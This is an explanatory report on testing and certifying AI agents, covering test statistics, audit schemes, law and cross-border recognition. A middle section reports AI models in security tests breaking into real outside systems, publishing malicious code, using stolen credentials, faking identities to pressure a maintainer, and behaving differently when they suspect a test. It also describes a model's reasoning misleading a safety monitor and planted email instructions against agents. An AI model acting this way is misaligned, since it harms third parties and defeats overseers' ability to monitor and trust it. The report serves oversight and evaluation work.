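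The test tasks must also resemble the real ones. They don't when somebody attacks the agent, because attackers choose their emails deliberately. A planted instruction that might turn up by chance once in a million emails can work every time a criminal sends it. The tester therefore needs a separate exercise in which specialists try to break the agent and record how much effort it took.

Finally, the formula assumes that the grader notices every failure. If the grader misses half of them, 300 tests with no recorded failures support an upper bound of only 2 percent on the failure rate.

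Engineers can establish a very low failure rate with fewer agent runs by testing the permission checks separately. Suppose 300 clean runs show that the database agent attempts a forbidden deletion at most 1 percent of the time. They could then send 30,000 forbidden deletions to the software that checks permissions, without using the model. If the software blocks them all, its failure rate is at most about 1 in 10,000. Multiplying the two rates gives at most about one wrongful deletion in a million tasks. But the multiplication is valid only if the agent doesn't keep probing the check until it finds a weakness.

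### How far laboratories agree

For Brazil to accept a test done in Singapore, laboratories in the two countries need to get similar results from the same agent. A network of government AI institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has run three joint exercises to develop shared testing methods. The US, UK and Singaporean institutes led the first, a proof of concept on a single model, in November 2024, according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

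The second examined how well models follow safety rules in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), a web page from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The effectiveness of safeguards and the reliability of automated graders both varied by language.

The third exercise, in July 2025, was the first to test agents. Nine participants from four continents and Oceania examined leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) *International joint testing exercise*. Singapore's institute led the work on leaks and fraud, and UK AISI led on cybersecurity. The participants concentrated on problems with testing methods and did not try to rank the models.

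Grading was one of those problems. In a later exercise on data leaks, Singapore AISI recalled that agents had difficulty with even routine handling of sensitive data, and that automated and human graders could reach different verdicts because opinions differed about a task and its context. For example, if the invoice agent told the wholesaler's sales manager that the hospital pays late, one grader might call it a leak and another might call it ordinary office communication. A certification standard would need worked examples of such cases and a procedure for settling disagreements.

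Even laboratories with identical methods will get different failure rates by chance. If an agent fails 10 percent of the time and two laboratories each run it 100 times, their measured failure rates will differ by more than 8 percentage points about once in 20 comparisons. Countries that accept each other's tests should therefore agree in advance on how large a difference they will tolerate.

### The break-ins that Anthropic's tests did not predict

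Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) was the company's first account of the three break-ins that followed from a configuration error. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case in transcripts its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

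At first the company considered the break-ins closer to operational failures than to misconduct by the models, because the models' written reasoning often described the outside systems as part of a simulation. In September it revised that view, saying it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. The models had explained away considerable evidence that the systems were real, and had recklessly pursued their tasks.

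The revision rests partly on experiments in which researchers restarted the models partway through the incidents and changed the evidence they saw. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 had published malicious software and used stolen credentials. Making it clearer that the systems were real did not meaningfully change the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

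Claude Opus 4.7 failed for a different reason. It identified its target as a real company but assumed the exercise permitted the attack. It acted against the company in about 69 percent of unmodified replays, in 23 percent after the researchers added a notice forbidding access, and in none after a direct note from the operator. A clear statement of scope would therefore probably have prevented this incident but might not have stopped Mythos 5.

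Anthropic wrote, "Our pre-release auditing did not warn us." The company had never given a model a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within the rules. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried to abort, but the test's abort command didn't work. Before the session ended, the model tried to give up seven more times and broke into an outsider's system. A certification test should deliberately include impossible tasks, provide a working way to stop, and count stopping as a success.

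Anthropic had an earlier test result that could have served as a warning. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting a legitimate obstacle and one without. The version without the exercises did slightly worse in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as intended and respects its limits. Anthropic released that version because the difference was within the usual variation and employees found it more usable. It now thinks leaving out the exercises was a mistake. Confirming a small regression takes many test runs. For example, distinguishing a failure rate of 4 percent from one of 3 percent takes about 5,000 independent runs of each version.

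### Two readings of one incident

UK AISI had its own incident in the same month, according to its *Incident Report*. It ran a security challenge 122 times across seven models, with internet access deliberately on and the developers' security filters off. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

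Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs included unsanctioned actions. Some runs had faulty instructions that made the task look unsolvable within the rules. If the runs had been independent, the true rate under these conditions could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 35 percent. But one agent left public messages that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent and the uncertainty is greater.

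Both organizations then built simulated versions of such challenges and tested several models. UK AISI's results appear in a report by its own researchers, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. Anthropic's come from its September assessment:

| Model | Anthropic: took at least one severely harmful action | UK AISI: tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
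|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82 percent | 60 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39 percent | 8 percent |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31 percent | 1 percent |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33 percent | 0.3 percent |

Both tests put Mythos 5 far ahead of the others, but they differ about a hundredfold on Mythos 5.1. Much of the gap probably comes from different definitions of failure. Anthropic counted several kinds of serious misconduct, including faking an identity, while UK AISI's figures in the table count only the last stage of an attack. Anthropic also warns that its rates are probably too high, because its test software tried to provoke bad behavior. If a standard allowed a failure rate of 5 percent without specifying how to define failure and run the test, Mythos 5.1 would pass one laboratory's test and fail the other's.

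Anthropic and UK AISI also disagreed about why newer models do better. Each replayed the July incident with other models. Brinsa reports that newer models began the attack between 0 and 13 percent of the time in Anthropic's replays, compared with 83 percent for Mythos 5. According to Brinsa, Anthropic doubts that the newer models did better because they knew they were being tested. UK AISI is less sure of that. In its replays, every model except Opus 5.5 continued the attack at least some of the time, and Järviniemi and colleagues think Opus 5.5 may have behaved better partly because it suspected a test.

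### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, and it can bias a result in either direction. The model may behave better than it would in ordinary use if it suspects that its conduct is being tested, or worse if it thinks its surroundings are simulated and therefore nobody can get hurt.

Järviniemi and colleagues found evidence of both suspicions. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 percent of its runs, while the newer Anthropic models, which attacked much less often, raised it far more often. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32 percent of runs, but in 89 percent it said that its tool results were fabricated. The results were in fact fabricated, so it might behave better with real tools.

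The evidence does not yet show how much of the fall in attacks comes from better training. Some real improvement is plausible, because Anthropic found that adding exercises about respecting limits reduced biased reasoning in simulated tests. But a certifier has to decide whether an agent is safe in ordinary use, and UK AISI's caution is the better basis for that decision until someone establishes how much training contributed.

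Awareness of being tested seems to be affecting models' choices more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, discusses Anthropic's published test results for Claude Mythos 5.2. A judge model found signs in 43 percent of audit transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped one of the model's choices, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. The post criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behavior.

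A tester could estimate the effect by running the same tasks in several environments, some of which look much more like tests than others. If the agent fails more often when it is less suspicious of being tested, the certificate should rely on the higher failure rate. UK AISI has built a more realistic simulation that substantially reduces how often models consider whether they are being tested. However, in another UK AISI study, all the models could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when asked directly.

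Asking a model about its behavior is a poor substitute for observing it. Mythos 5 went ahead with the simulated attack in situations where it said, when asked separately, that doing so would harm a real person. In another study, UK AISI found that models described their own attempted cheating as wrong less than half the time.

A model's explanations can also mislead an automated grader. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions in the first incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, leaving only the instructions, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half. Graders should therefore score the actions before they see the explanation.

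### What a test can stop

Tests can stop a commercially important release. Reuters reported on September 28, 2026, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported increased deception and difficulty keeping to authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

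By contrast, OpenAI released the earlier GPT-6 Astra even though UK AISI's pre-release tests found that, in simulations, it carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than OpenAI's previous models (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). That decision may have been reasonable, since UK AISI had switched off filters designed to block such attacks. But OpenAI made both decisions itself, under its own standards, whereas a certification scheme would set the pass mark before anyone knew the result.

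Some failures appear only after long use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before wider internal use of the model, but the most worrying behavior emerged only later, during monitored use. The think tank concludes that tests before release are necessary but that controls should rely more on gradual release and live monitoring. The wholesaler could follow this advice at little expense if, for the first three months, its database agent moved "deleted" orders to a separate table where the clerk could recover them.

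### Evaluators need the developer's permission

Most of this evidence depended on cooperation that developers can refuse. UK AISI's researchers used the models' full reasoning and switched off security filters. To test models before release, they also need early access.

In September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to UK AISI first. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic had paused some outside security evaluations after the summer's incidents. Brinsa writes that the company has not explained the decision and that the reason may not have been entirely its own. UK AISI had caught Mythos 5 deceiving a real maintainer, but it could not require Anthropic to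 submit the new model.

An evaluator that could lose its access has a motive to soften its findings. UK AISI does not seem to have done so, since it published unflattering results about both Anthropic and OpenAI. But a small private laboratory with two or three large clients would find it harder to publish such results.

Anthropic's agreement with METR on its four break-ins is better than most. It gives METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which OpenAI did not provide for the Hugging Face investigation, and it lets employees share confidential information. But the first term is eight weeks, and both sides must agree to extend it.

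A certification standard could require the developer to give the tester the exact version it plans to sell, the model's reasoning, and runs with and without safeguards. The developer could correct errors and ask the tester to withhold dangerous details, but it could not block publication of the result. A developer that refused these terms would get no certificate, which would matter only if customers or the law required one.

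Developers who hand over a model for testing would be entitled to ask the tester to take precautions, because a careless tester can let an agent affect people outside the test. After its July incident, UK AISI decided to require a justification for any internet access, monitor runs as they happen, and check that each task can be solved within the rules. Whoever accredits testing laboratories should verify that they take these precautions before any developer has to hand over a model.

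## Issuing, renewing and withdrawing certificates

A test result describes one version of an agent under one set of conditions. A certificate presents that result to buyers and regulators who never saw the test, so the certifier has to define exactly what it covers. It could cover an organization's processes, a particular agent with stated permissions, or the underlying model, and a badge on a company's website rarely makes clear which.

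| What the certificate covers | What a buyer or regulator can conclude | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The organization's processes | Somebody at the company is responsible for AI risks, assesses them and follows up problems | How any particular agent behaves |
| One agent with stated permissions | This version kept within its limits in the tests, with these tools | How it behaves with other tools or after an update |
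| The underlying model | Testers looked for certain dangerous abilities and tendencies and found none above the limit | How much damage it could do with the permissions a deployer grants |

A wholesaler buying a database agent would learn most from a certificate for that agent. A regulator would also want one for the model, because many agents share it. Model certification is the least developed of the three, and the testing body that Hassabis proposed would come closest to providing it.

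### An ISO/IEC 42001 audit, step by step

The best-known AI certificate, ISO/IEC 42001, covers a company's processes. AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all hold it, some only for parts of their AI operations, according to CEPA. The standard requires a company to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems.

ISO writes the standard but doesn't inspect anyone. Private certifiers do that, and the company pays them. Suppose the Dutch software company that sells the wholesaler its invoice agent applies for a certificate:

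1. The company defines the scope. It states whether it provides, produces or uses AI, and which parts of its business the certificate will cover. It might include its invoice products and leave out a new database agent.
2. It assesses its risks, goes through the standard's list of 38 controls, gives reasons for any it leaves out, and audits itself.
3. In stage 1, the certifier reads the documents and checks the design of the company's system for managing AI.
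4. In stage 2, auditors interview staff and sample records to see whether the company does what the documents describe. They might pick five past changes to the invoice agent and ask for the risk assessment behind each.
5. The company corrects what the auditors found. A major failure blocks the certificate until the company fixes it, while a minor one needs only a credible plan.
6. Somebody at the certifier who took no part in the audit makes the decision.

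According to *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, a guide from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry nonprofit, the certificate lasts three years, with a lighter surveillance audit every year. Auditors may read the company's test results for its agents but don't have to run tests themselves. A company could therefore pass with an agent that fails often, as long as the company had measured the failures, decided to accept them and recorded why.

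A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, governs the certifiers. ISO (2025) describes it as a set of additions to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rulebook for bodies that certify management systems. It covers auditors' knowledge of AI, their impartiality and their conflicts of interest. The general rulebook already bars a certifier from advising companies on their management systems, because it would then be auditing its own advice. ISO/IEC 42006 came out in July 2025, 19 months after the standard that certifiers audit against, so they issued the earliest certificates without AI-specific international rules for auditors.

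National accreditation bodies oversee certifiers by reviewing their files and watching their auditors at work, and can suspend their accreditation. In January 2026 the UK Accreditation Service accredited the British Standards Institution (BSI), the first certifier under its scheme for ISO/IEC 42001. An unaccredited firm can still sell a certificate that looks much the same, so a buyer should check for the accreditation body's mark as well as the certifier's.

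### Certificates aimed at agents

AIUC-1 is the most prominent scheme that certifies agents themselves. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup, launched it in 2025. It has more than 50 controls in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society.

*What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes how a company gets the certificate. Sigman works for Schellman, the first firm that AIUC approved as an auditor. The applicant first chooses which agents to submit. AIUC compares their safeguards with the standard, helps the applicant fix what is missing, and then tests the agents with attacks such as planted instructions and attempts to extract data. Finally, the auditor reviews the evidence. The process usually takes four to eight weeks. Sensiba, another audit firm that works with AIUC, adds that the auditor must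 examine production code, configuration and logs, which is more thorough than reading policies.

The certificate lasts 12 months, and AIUC tests the agent again every quarter. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) says the library of attacks contains more than 5,000 scenarios, many of them variants of the same attack. The relevant number is how many suit a given agent's tools, since a voice agent and a database agent fail in different ways. Mindgard sells security testing for AI, so it gains when companies need to prepare for these tests, but it also reports that AIUC has published no list price and no procedure for an agent that fails a quarterly test. A buyer therefore can't know whether such an agent would lose its certificate the next day or keep it for months while the vendor worked on a fix.

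The number of certified agents is also hard to establish. The voice company ElevenLabs was the first to earn the certificate. On November 18, 2026, BlackLine, which sells accounting software, announced that it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn it (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). BlackLine defined that category itself, and it is so narrow that being first in it means little. Mindgard lists Cisco and JPMorgan Chase among the early adopters, but it mostly describes them helping to write the standard, which is a much smaller commitment than submitting an agent for certification.

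The main objection to AIUC-1 is that one company does too many of the jobs. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out that AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. The vendor picks its own auditor from AIUC's list. The standard doesn't define an AI agent, so the vendor decides what counts as one and which tools and data the audit covers. According to Sigman's account, AIUC also helps applicants repair their safeguards shortly before testing them. The rulebook for ISO certifiers is partly meant to prevent this kind of help.

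AIUC's founders answer that the insurance keeps them honest, because a careless certificate would cost them money if the agent caused a loss. The argument has some merit. American fire insurers backed Underwriters Laboratories in the 1890s because they were paying for fires caused by bad wiring. But according to Mindgard, AIUC isn't a licensed insurer. It designs and prices the policies, a partner carries the risk, and AIUC earns commission, part of which may depend on the number of claims. AIUC therefore gains from every new customer but loses less from a bad certificate than an insurer would.

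In October 2026 AIUC partnered with the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. The AICPA oversees SOC 2, a widely used report in which an accounting firm examines how a service company protects its customers' data. The new offering combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). The two organizations, which are selling the offering, call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). The partnership will probably help AIUC-1's sales more than its independence. Accountants have established rules on independence, but companies choose and pay their SOC 2 auditors too, and Zeltser writes that auditors' promises of "fast and easy" reports have already damaged trust in SOC 2.

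The Cloud Security Alliance's own scheme, STAR for AI, asks for less technical evidence about an agent. At Level 1, a company fills in a questionnaire about its AI service, with no outside audit. The audit firm Linford & Co's *CSA STAR for AI & ISO/IEC 42001* counts 320 questions on 247 controls. The Cloud Security Alliance will have AI software grade the answers for $595, or free for corporate members, and award a badge if they pass. The company gets feedback and may try up to ten times a year. Retries are reasonable for a form meant to teach good practice, but software that only grades written answers can't detect false ones.

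Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR for AI Level 2 Certification* (2026) explains that a company qualifies for Level 2 by submitting a certificate from outside auditors for ISO/IEC 27001 (the standard for managing information security), ISO/IEC 42001, or both. The company pays a fee based on its number of employees, in addition to what it pays the auditors. One advantage of STAR is its public registry, where the wholesaler could quickly check a vendor's claim. But a Level 2 listing is based on certificates for processes, so the wholesaler would learn little from it about whether a particular agent deletes orders.

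### What the law requires

In seven of the eight high-risk areas of use listed in the EU's AI Act, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, without an independent examiner. It checks its quality controls and technical documents against the law, signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the system. If the Dutch company's agent started to assess the credit of individual customers, it would become high-risk, but nobody outside the company would have to examine it first.

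Biometric systems are the exception, because their providers need an outside examiner, known as a notified body, unless they have fully applied the relevant European standards. AI in products such as lifts and medical devices goes through the existing procedures for those products, many of which also involve a notified body. A notified body's certificate can last up to four years for the listed areas and five for products, which is a very long time for software that changes every few months. For most agents, then, a CE mark will mean that the provider has declared that it obeyed the law and can be punished if it didn't. This gives buyers some assurance, but less than many of them will assume.

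Illinois goes further for the biggest developers by requiring yearly independent audits, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer. According to Cooley, the auditor must judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, assess its internal controls, identify material deviations and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version, and send the report to the state's emergency agency and attorney general.

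Illinois's audits check compliance, so they resemble an ISO/IEC 42001 audit more than a test of an agent. Their first weakness is that auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices," according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, but hardly any such standards exist yet for catastrophic risks from AI. The second is that the developer hires the auditor, although the law forbids certain conflicts of interest. Cooley warns its clients that a candid report could guide regulators and serve as evidence in a lawsuit, which gives a developer a strong reason to prefer an auditor who words criticism mildly.

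### When a certificate should lapse

All these schemes have to deal with agents that change, and most do so by re-examining them at fixed intervals. If an agent changes at a random time, the new version runs unexamined for an average of about six weeks under quarterly tests and six months under yearly audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, but the audit stays annual.

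Under other schemes, a change can itself trigger reassessment or suspension. Vietnam's AI law requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a significant change, Cooley reports. UL Solutions, formerly Underwriters Laboratories, certifies AI products for three years with annual visits and can suspend a certificate if the product changes, according to AI CERTs. The EU's AI Act makes a sensible exception to its rule on substantial modifications for changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment. Similarly, a vendor could certify an agent with up to three named email tools and switch between them without a new assessment.

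For agents, the triggers could look like this:

| Event | What happens to the certificate | What the certifier checks |
|---|---|---|
| New model | It doesn't cover the new version; the old version stays certified | The full set of tests |
| New tool | It doesn't cover use of the tool, unless the vendor had it assessed in advance | Tasks that use the tool, alone and with the existing ones |
| Wider permissions | It covers only the old permissions | The agent's risk tier, then tests of what it can now do |
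| Serious incident | The certifier reviews it within days and suspends it if the failure could recur | The cause, the repair and a replay of the incident |
| Growing memory, or drift in use | It stays valid until the next quarterly test | A copy of the agent with its current memory |
| No known change | It expires after 12 months | A sample of old tests and all new ones |

A new model is the most disruptive trigger for recertification. If a developer releases one every two months and certification takes four to eight weeks, a vendor that switched to each one immediately would lack a valid certificate for between about half and nearly all of the time. The vendor should instead keep running the certified version until the new one passes. The developer must therefore keep old versions available for at least that long and warn vendors before altering one.

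After a serious incident, it makes sense to suspend the certificate only while the same failure could happen again, and to withdraw it permanently only if the vendor hides an incident or refuses to repair the cause. Cancelling the certificate after every reported incident would discourage reporting.

### An agent gains access to the database

In January, the Dutch company obtains a certificate for its invoice agent. The certificate lists the model version and two permissions: reading the ledger, and sending up to 20 reminders a day to existing customers. In May, the wholesaler's clerk is tired of correcting payment records by hand and wants the agent to correct them directly in the production database.

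1. The clerk asks for database access on the agent's behalf. The authorization server compares the request with the permissions on the certificate and refuses.
2. The wholesaler reclassifies the agent. A mistake in the production database can spread to shipping and accounts, so the agent moves from the middle risk tier to the high one.
3. The Dutch company asks the certifier to extend the certificate. It asks for as little as will do the job, namely changing the payment status of an invoice, without deleting anything.
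4. The certifier builds a copy of the database with invented customers and gives the agent 3,000 tasks. At ten minutes each, 100 copies of the agent finish in five hours. Building the test and judging doubtful cases takes two weeks.
5. The certifier also repeats the email tests. The agent passed them in January, but it couldn't read the whole database then. Now a planted instruction could make it email out every customer's payment history.
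6. Two runs fail. A customer's email claims that an invoice has been settled, and the agent marks it as paid without checking the bank record. The Dutch company changes the software so that only a matching bank payment allows the change.
7. The agent passes a fresh set of 3,000 tasks, and in mid-June the certifier issues an amended certificate.

The agent sent reminders under its old certificate throughout, because it had not yet received the new access. The Dutch company's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate didn't change. Even a perfect second test can't rule out a failure rate of 0.1 percent. At 20 corrections a day, that would be one wrong entry every 50 days, so the wholesaler should also keep a way to undo the corrections.

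Step 1 is the weak point. An impatient clerk could give the agent a colleague's database password. The certificate would then no longer describe the agent accurately, and nobody outside the wholesaler would know. A certifier could catch this by comparing the agent's logs with its certified permissions every quarter, which software can do in minutes.

### When the client pays the auditor

In nearly every scheme described so far, the company being examined chooses and pays its examiner. The best evidence on the effects of this arrangement is *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues. The Indian state of Gujarat required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions. In a two-year experiment with the state's regulator, the researchers randomly placed 233 of 473 plants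 under new rules.

The researchers assigned auditors to those plants at random, instead of letting the plants choose, and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants, without telling the auditors in advance which ones. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, the auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but the repeat measurements found that 59 percent did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at once reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than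 from differences between auditors. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average.

The experiment has limits as evidence for AI. It changed several things together, so Duflo and colleagues couldn't fully separate the effect of random assignment from the effects of central payment or repeat measurements. Auditing agents also leaves more room for leniency than measuring dust with an instrument, because the auditor often has to judge whether an action was a failure. If anything, that makes the auditor's incentives more important. In a study of nearly 17,000 audits of factory working conditions, Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill similarly found that auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when its customer did.

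Whether certified companies perform better is less clear. Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied Responsible Care, a safety and environmental program of the American chemical industry, in the years before it required outside certification. Its members reduced their pollution more slowly than other chemical companies. But Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash found that American plants certified to ISO 14001, an environmental management standard that involves outside auditors, cut toxic emissions more than similar uncertified plants. David Levine and Toffel compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies certified to ISO 9001, the general quality standard, with similar uncertified ones. The certified companies grew faster and were more likely to survive, but their overall injury costs did not clearly fall.

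Any advantage certified companies have may come partly from good companies being more willing to apply, and none of these studies can completely rule that out. Together, the studies suggest that an outside audit of processes helps somewhat with what the standard covers and much less with anything else. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is therefore modest evidence of orderly management and weak evidence about how an agent behaves.

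Such an audit failed completely at Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier, approved PIP's quality system, but for years PIP filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical grade described in its documents. TÜV Rheinland visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, so staff could hide the industrial silicone. It never tested an implant or compared PIP's silicone purchases with its output. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, by which time around 300,000 women had received PIP implants.

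TÜV Rheinland argued that it was also a victim of the fraud, and that the law had not required it to do more. The EU's Court of Justice largely agreed on the law in 2017, ruling that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices unless they had reason for suspicion. A Paris appeal court nevertheless found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. A vendor of agents could copy PIP's method with little effort, by submitting a cautious version for the test and selling a less cautious one.

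### Giving auditors a reason to be honest

Gujarat's remedies transfer to agents fairly well. An accreditation body could assign auditors at random and pay them from a fund to which every applicant contributes. Some auditors won't understand the product they are assigned, as vendors will object, so the body could draw from separate lists for, say, coding agents and payment agents. The market's size is a harder problem because it is still small. At least three firms audit for AIUC-1. A random draw among three is better than letting the vendor choose, but auditors will still get to know every client.

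Repeat checks should work better for agents than for factories. A factory's smoke has dispersed by the time a second engineer arrives, but a certifier can store an exact copy of the agent it tested. Another laboratory can then run the same tasks on that copy months later, which can reveal whether the first auditor was too lenient. To catch a vendor that, like PIP, sells a different product from the one it shows the certifier, the certifier also needs to test the live product without notice, through an ordinary customer account. After the PIP scandal, the EU began to require unannounced audits of companies that make higher-risk medical devices at least once every five years. For agents, quarterly tests would be more suitable.

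Auditors need to face a penalty when a repeat check finds that they wrongly passed an agent. Suppose an auditor gains an amount G from a false pass, a share c of audits gets a repeat check, each check detects a false pass with probability d, and the auditor then loses P. A false pass is unprofitable on average only if c × d × P is greater than G. If a false pass would keep a client worth $100,000, one audit in ten is rechecked, and each recheck has a 50 percent chance of detecting the false pass, the penalty must exceed $2 million. Assigning auditors at random lowers that figure a great deal, because a client can no longer promise the auditor more work. If the only remaining gain is the $10,000 saved by skipping tests, a penalty above $200,000 is enough.

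Liability to victims could be part of the penalty, but in PIP's case it came more than a decade after the fraud was discovered, and a small audit firm might go bankrupt before paying. Certifiers could be required to carry insurance from an insurer that earns nothing from issuing the certificate. Losing accreditation is a faster penalty for a firm that depends on audits for its income, because the accreditation body can withdraw it within weeks of a failed repeat check.

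## Making standards and certificates count across borders

An accreditation body can punish a careless auditor only within its jurisdiction, which usually ends at a national border. Suppose the Dutch company's invoice agent runs on rented servers in Sweden, and the Portuguese wholesaler lets it log in to customers' ordering systems to match invoices with deliveries. The agent then cancels a Moroccan hospital's orders for dialysis filters, and the hospital has to postpone treatment for 40 patients. The incident involves five countries, including the United States, where the model's developer is based.

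The hospital wants the logs, but it has no contract with the Dutch company. Moroccan police could ask Sweden to preserve them under the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which all four countries have joined. But that treaty is for criminal investigations, and misreading a delivery note is probably not a crime. Even in criminal cases, formal requests for evidence between governments can be slow. A 2013 US review found that requests to the United States took about ten months on average, longer than the six months for which EU law will require companies to keep logs of high-risk systems.

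It is also unclear who should receive an incident report. Even if the agent counted as high-risk, the EU's AI Act would require the report to go to the member state where the incident happened, and Morocco is not in the EU. The Dutch company may hold a certificate for the agent, but Morocco does not have to accept it. If the certifier suspends the certificate the next day, nobody has to tell the hospital.

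At a summit in Barbados in November 2026, an interviewer asked Prime Minister Mia Mottley whether an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and whether Barbados should be able to cut off the company's models in an emergency. She said yes to both and wanted the cutoff to be a condition of sale, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people and would struggle to obtain that condition alone.

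### Accepting another country's certificate

Under a mutual recognition agreement, countries accept each other's tests or certificates. For example, Morocco might let a Dutch laboratory test an agent against Moroccan rules or, more ambitiously, accept Dutch rules as equivalent to its own. Both kinds of agreement can be slow to achieve. The EU and the United States agreed in 1998 to work toward recognizing each other's inspections of medicine factories, but didn't finish doing so for human medicines until 2019.

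The closest working model for agents is the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, under which about 30 countries accept one another's security certificates for products such as firewalls, smart cards and operating systems. Roughly half of them issue certificates, and the rest only accept them. China and Russia are not members. A certificate crosses borders like this:

1. The vendor writes a "security target," which states what the product protects, against which threats and in what surroundings.
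2. An approved laboratory in one member country tests the product against that document.
3. The country's certification body checks the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.
4. The certificate goes on a shared public list, and other members accept it without repeating the tests.
5. About every five years, experts from other members examine how the certification body works. If its work is poor, they can stop accepting its certificates.

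The members have only limited trust in one another's certificates. Until 2014 they accepted certificates up to level 4 on a seven-level scale of how thoroughly a product was examined. They now accept only the first two levels automatically, unless experts from several countries have jointly written the requirements for that type of product. Members can also refuse a certificate for national security reasons.

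A certificate can mislead foreign buyers who never read its conditions. Windows 2000 earned a level 4 certificate in 2002, and the next year the Blaster worm spread through Windows computers around the world. The certificate was accurate, but it applied only to well-managed computers whose users meant no harm. An AI agent's certificate would need to show the agent's permissions as prominently as its passing grade.

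Countries could jointly write requirements for one type of agent at a time, such as agents that change customers' records. The requirements would specify the test tasks, what counts as failure, and how far two laboratories' results may differ. The shared list of certified agents would have to be updated continuously, because agents change much faster than smart cards. A hospital's ordering system could then check the list whenever an agent logged in, and refuse one whose certifier had suspended its certificate an hour earlier.

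A separate network connects the national bodies that accredit laboratories and certifiers. Bodies from more than 100 countries take part in worldwide arrangements, which ILAC has long run for laboratories and the IAF for certifiers. Teams from other countries inspect each body about every four years. A Moroccan buyer can therefore have some confidence in a Dutch certifier without knowing anything about Dutch accreditation.

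These arrangements confirm that a certifier is competent, but they don't oblige a regulator to accept its certificates. They also don't make two different standards equivalent. CEPA points out that ISO/IEC 42001 and the new European standard overlap but are not interchangeable, so companies will probably adopt both. Large companies can afford the extra consultants and auditors, but small vendors may struggle to.

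### What trade law adds

Trade law gives governments a reason to choose the same standard. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a government that regulates a product must base its rules on the relevant international standard, unless the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for the purpose. A safety rule that follows the standard is presumed not to restrict trade unnecessarily.

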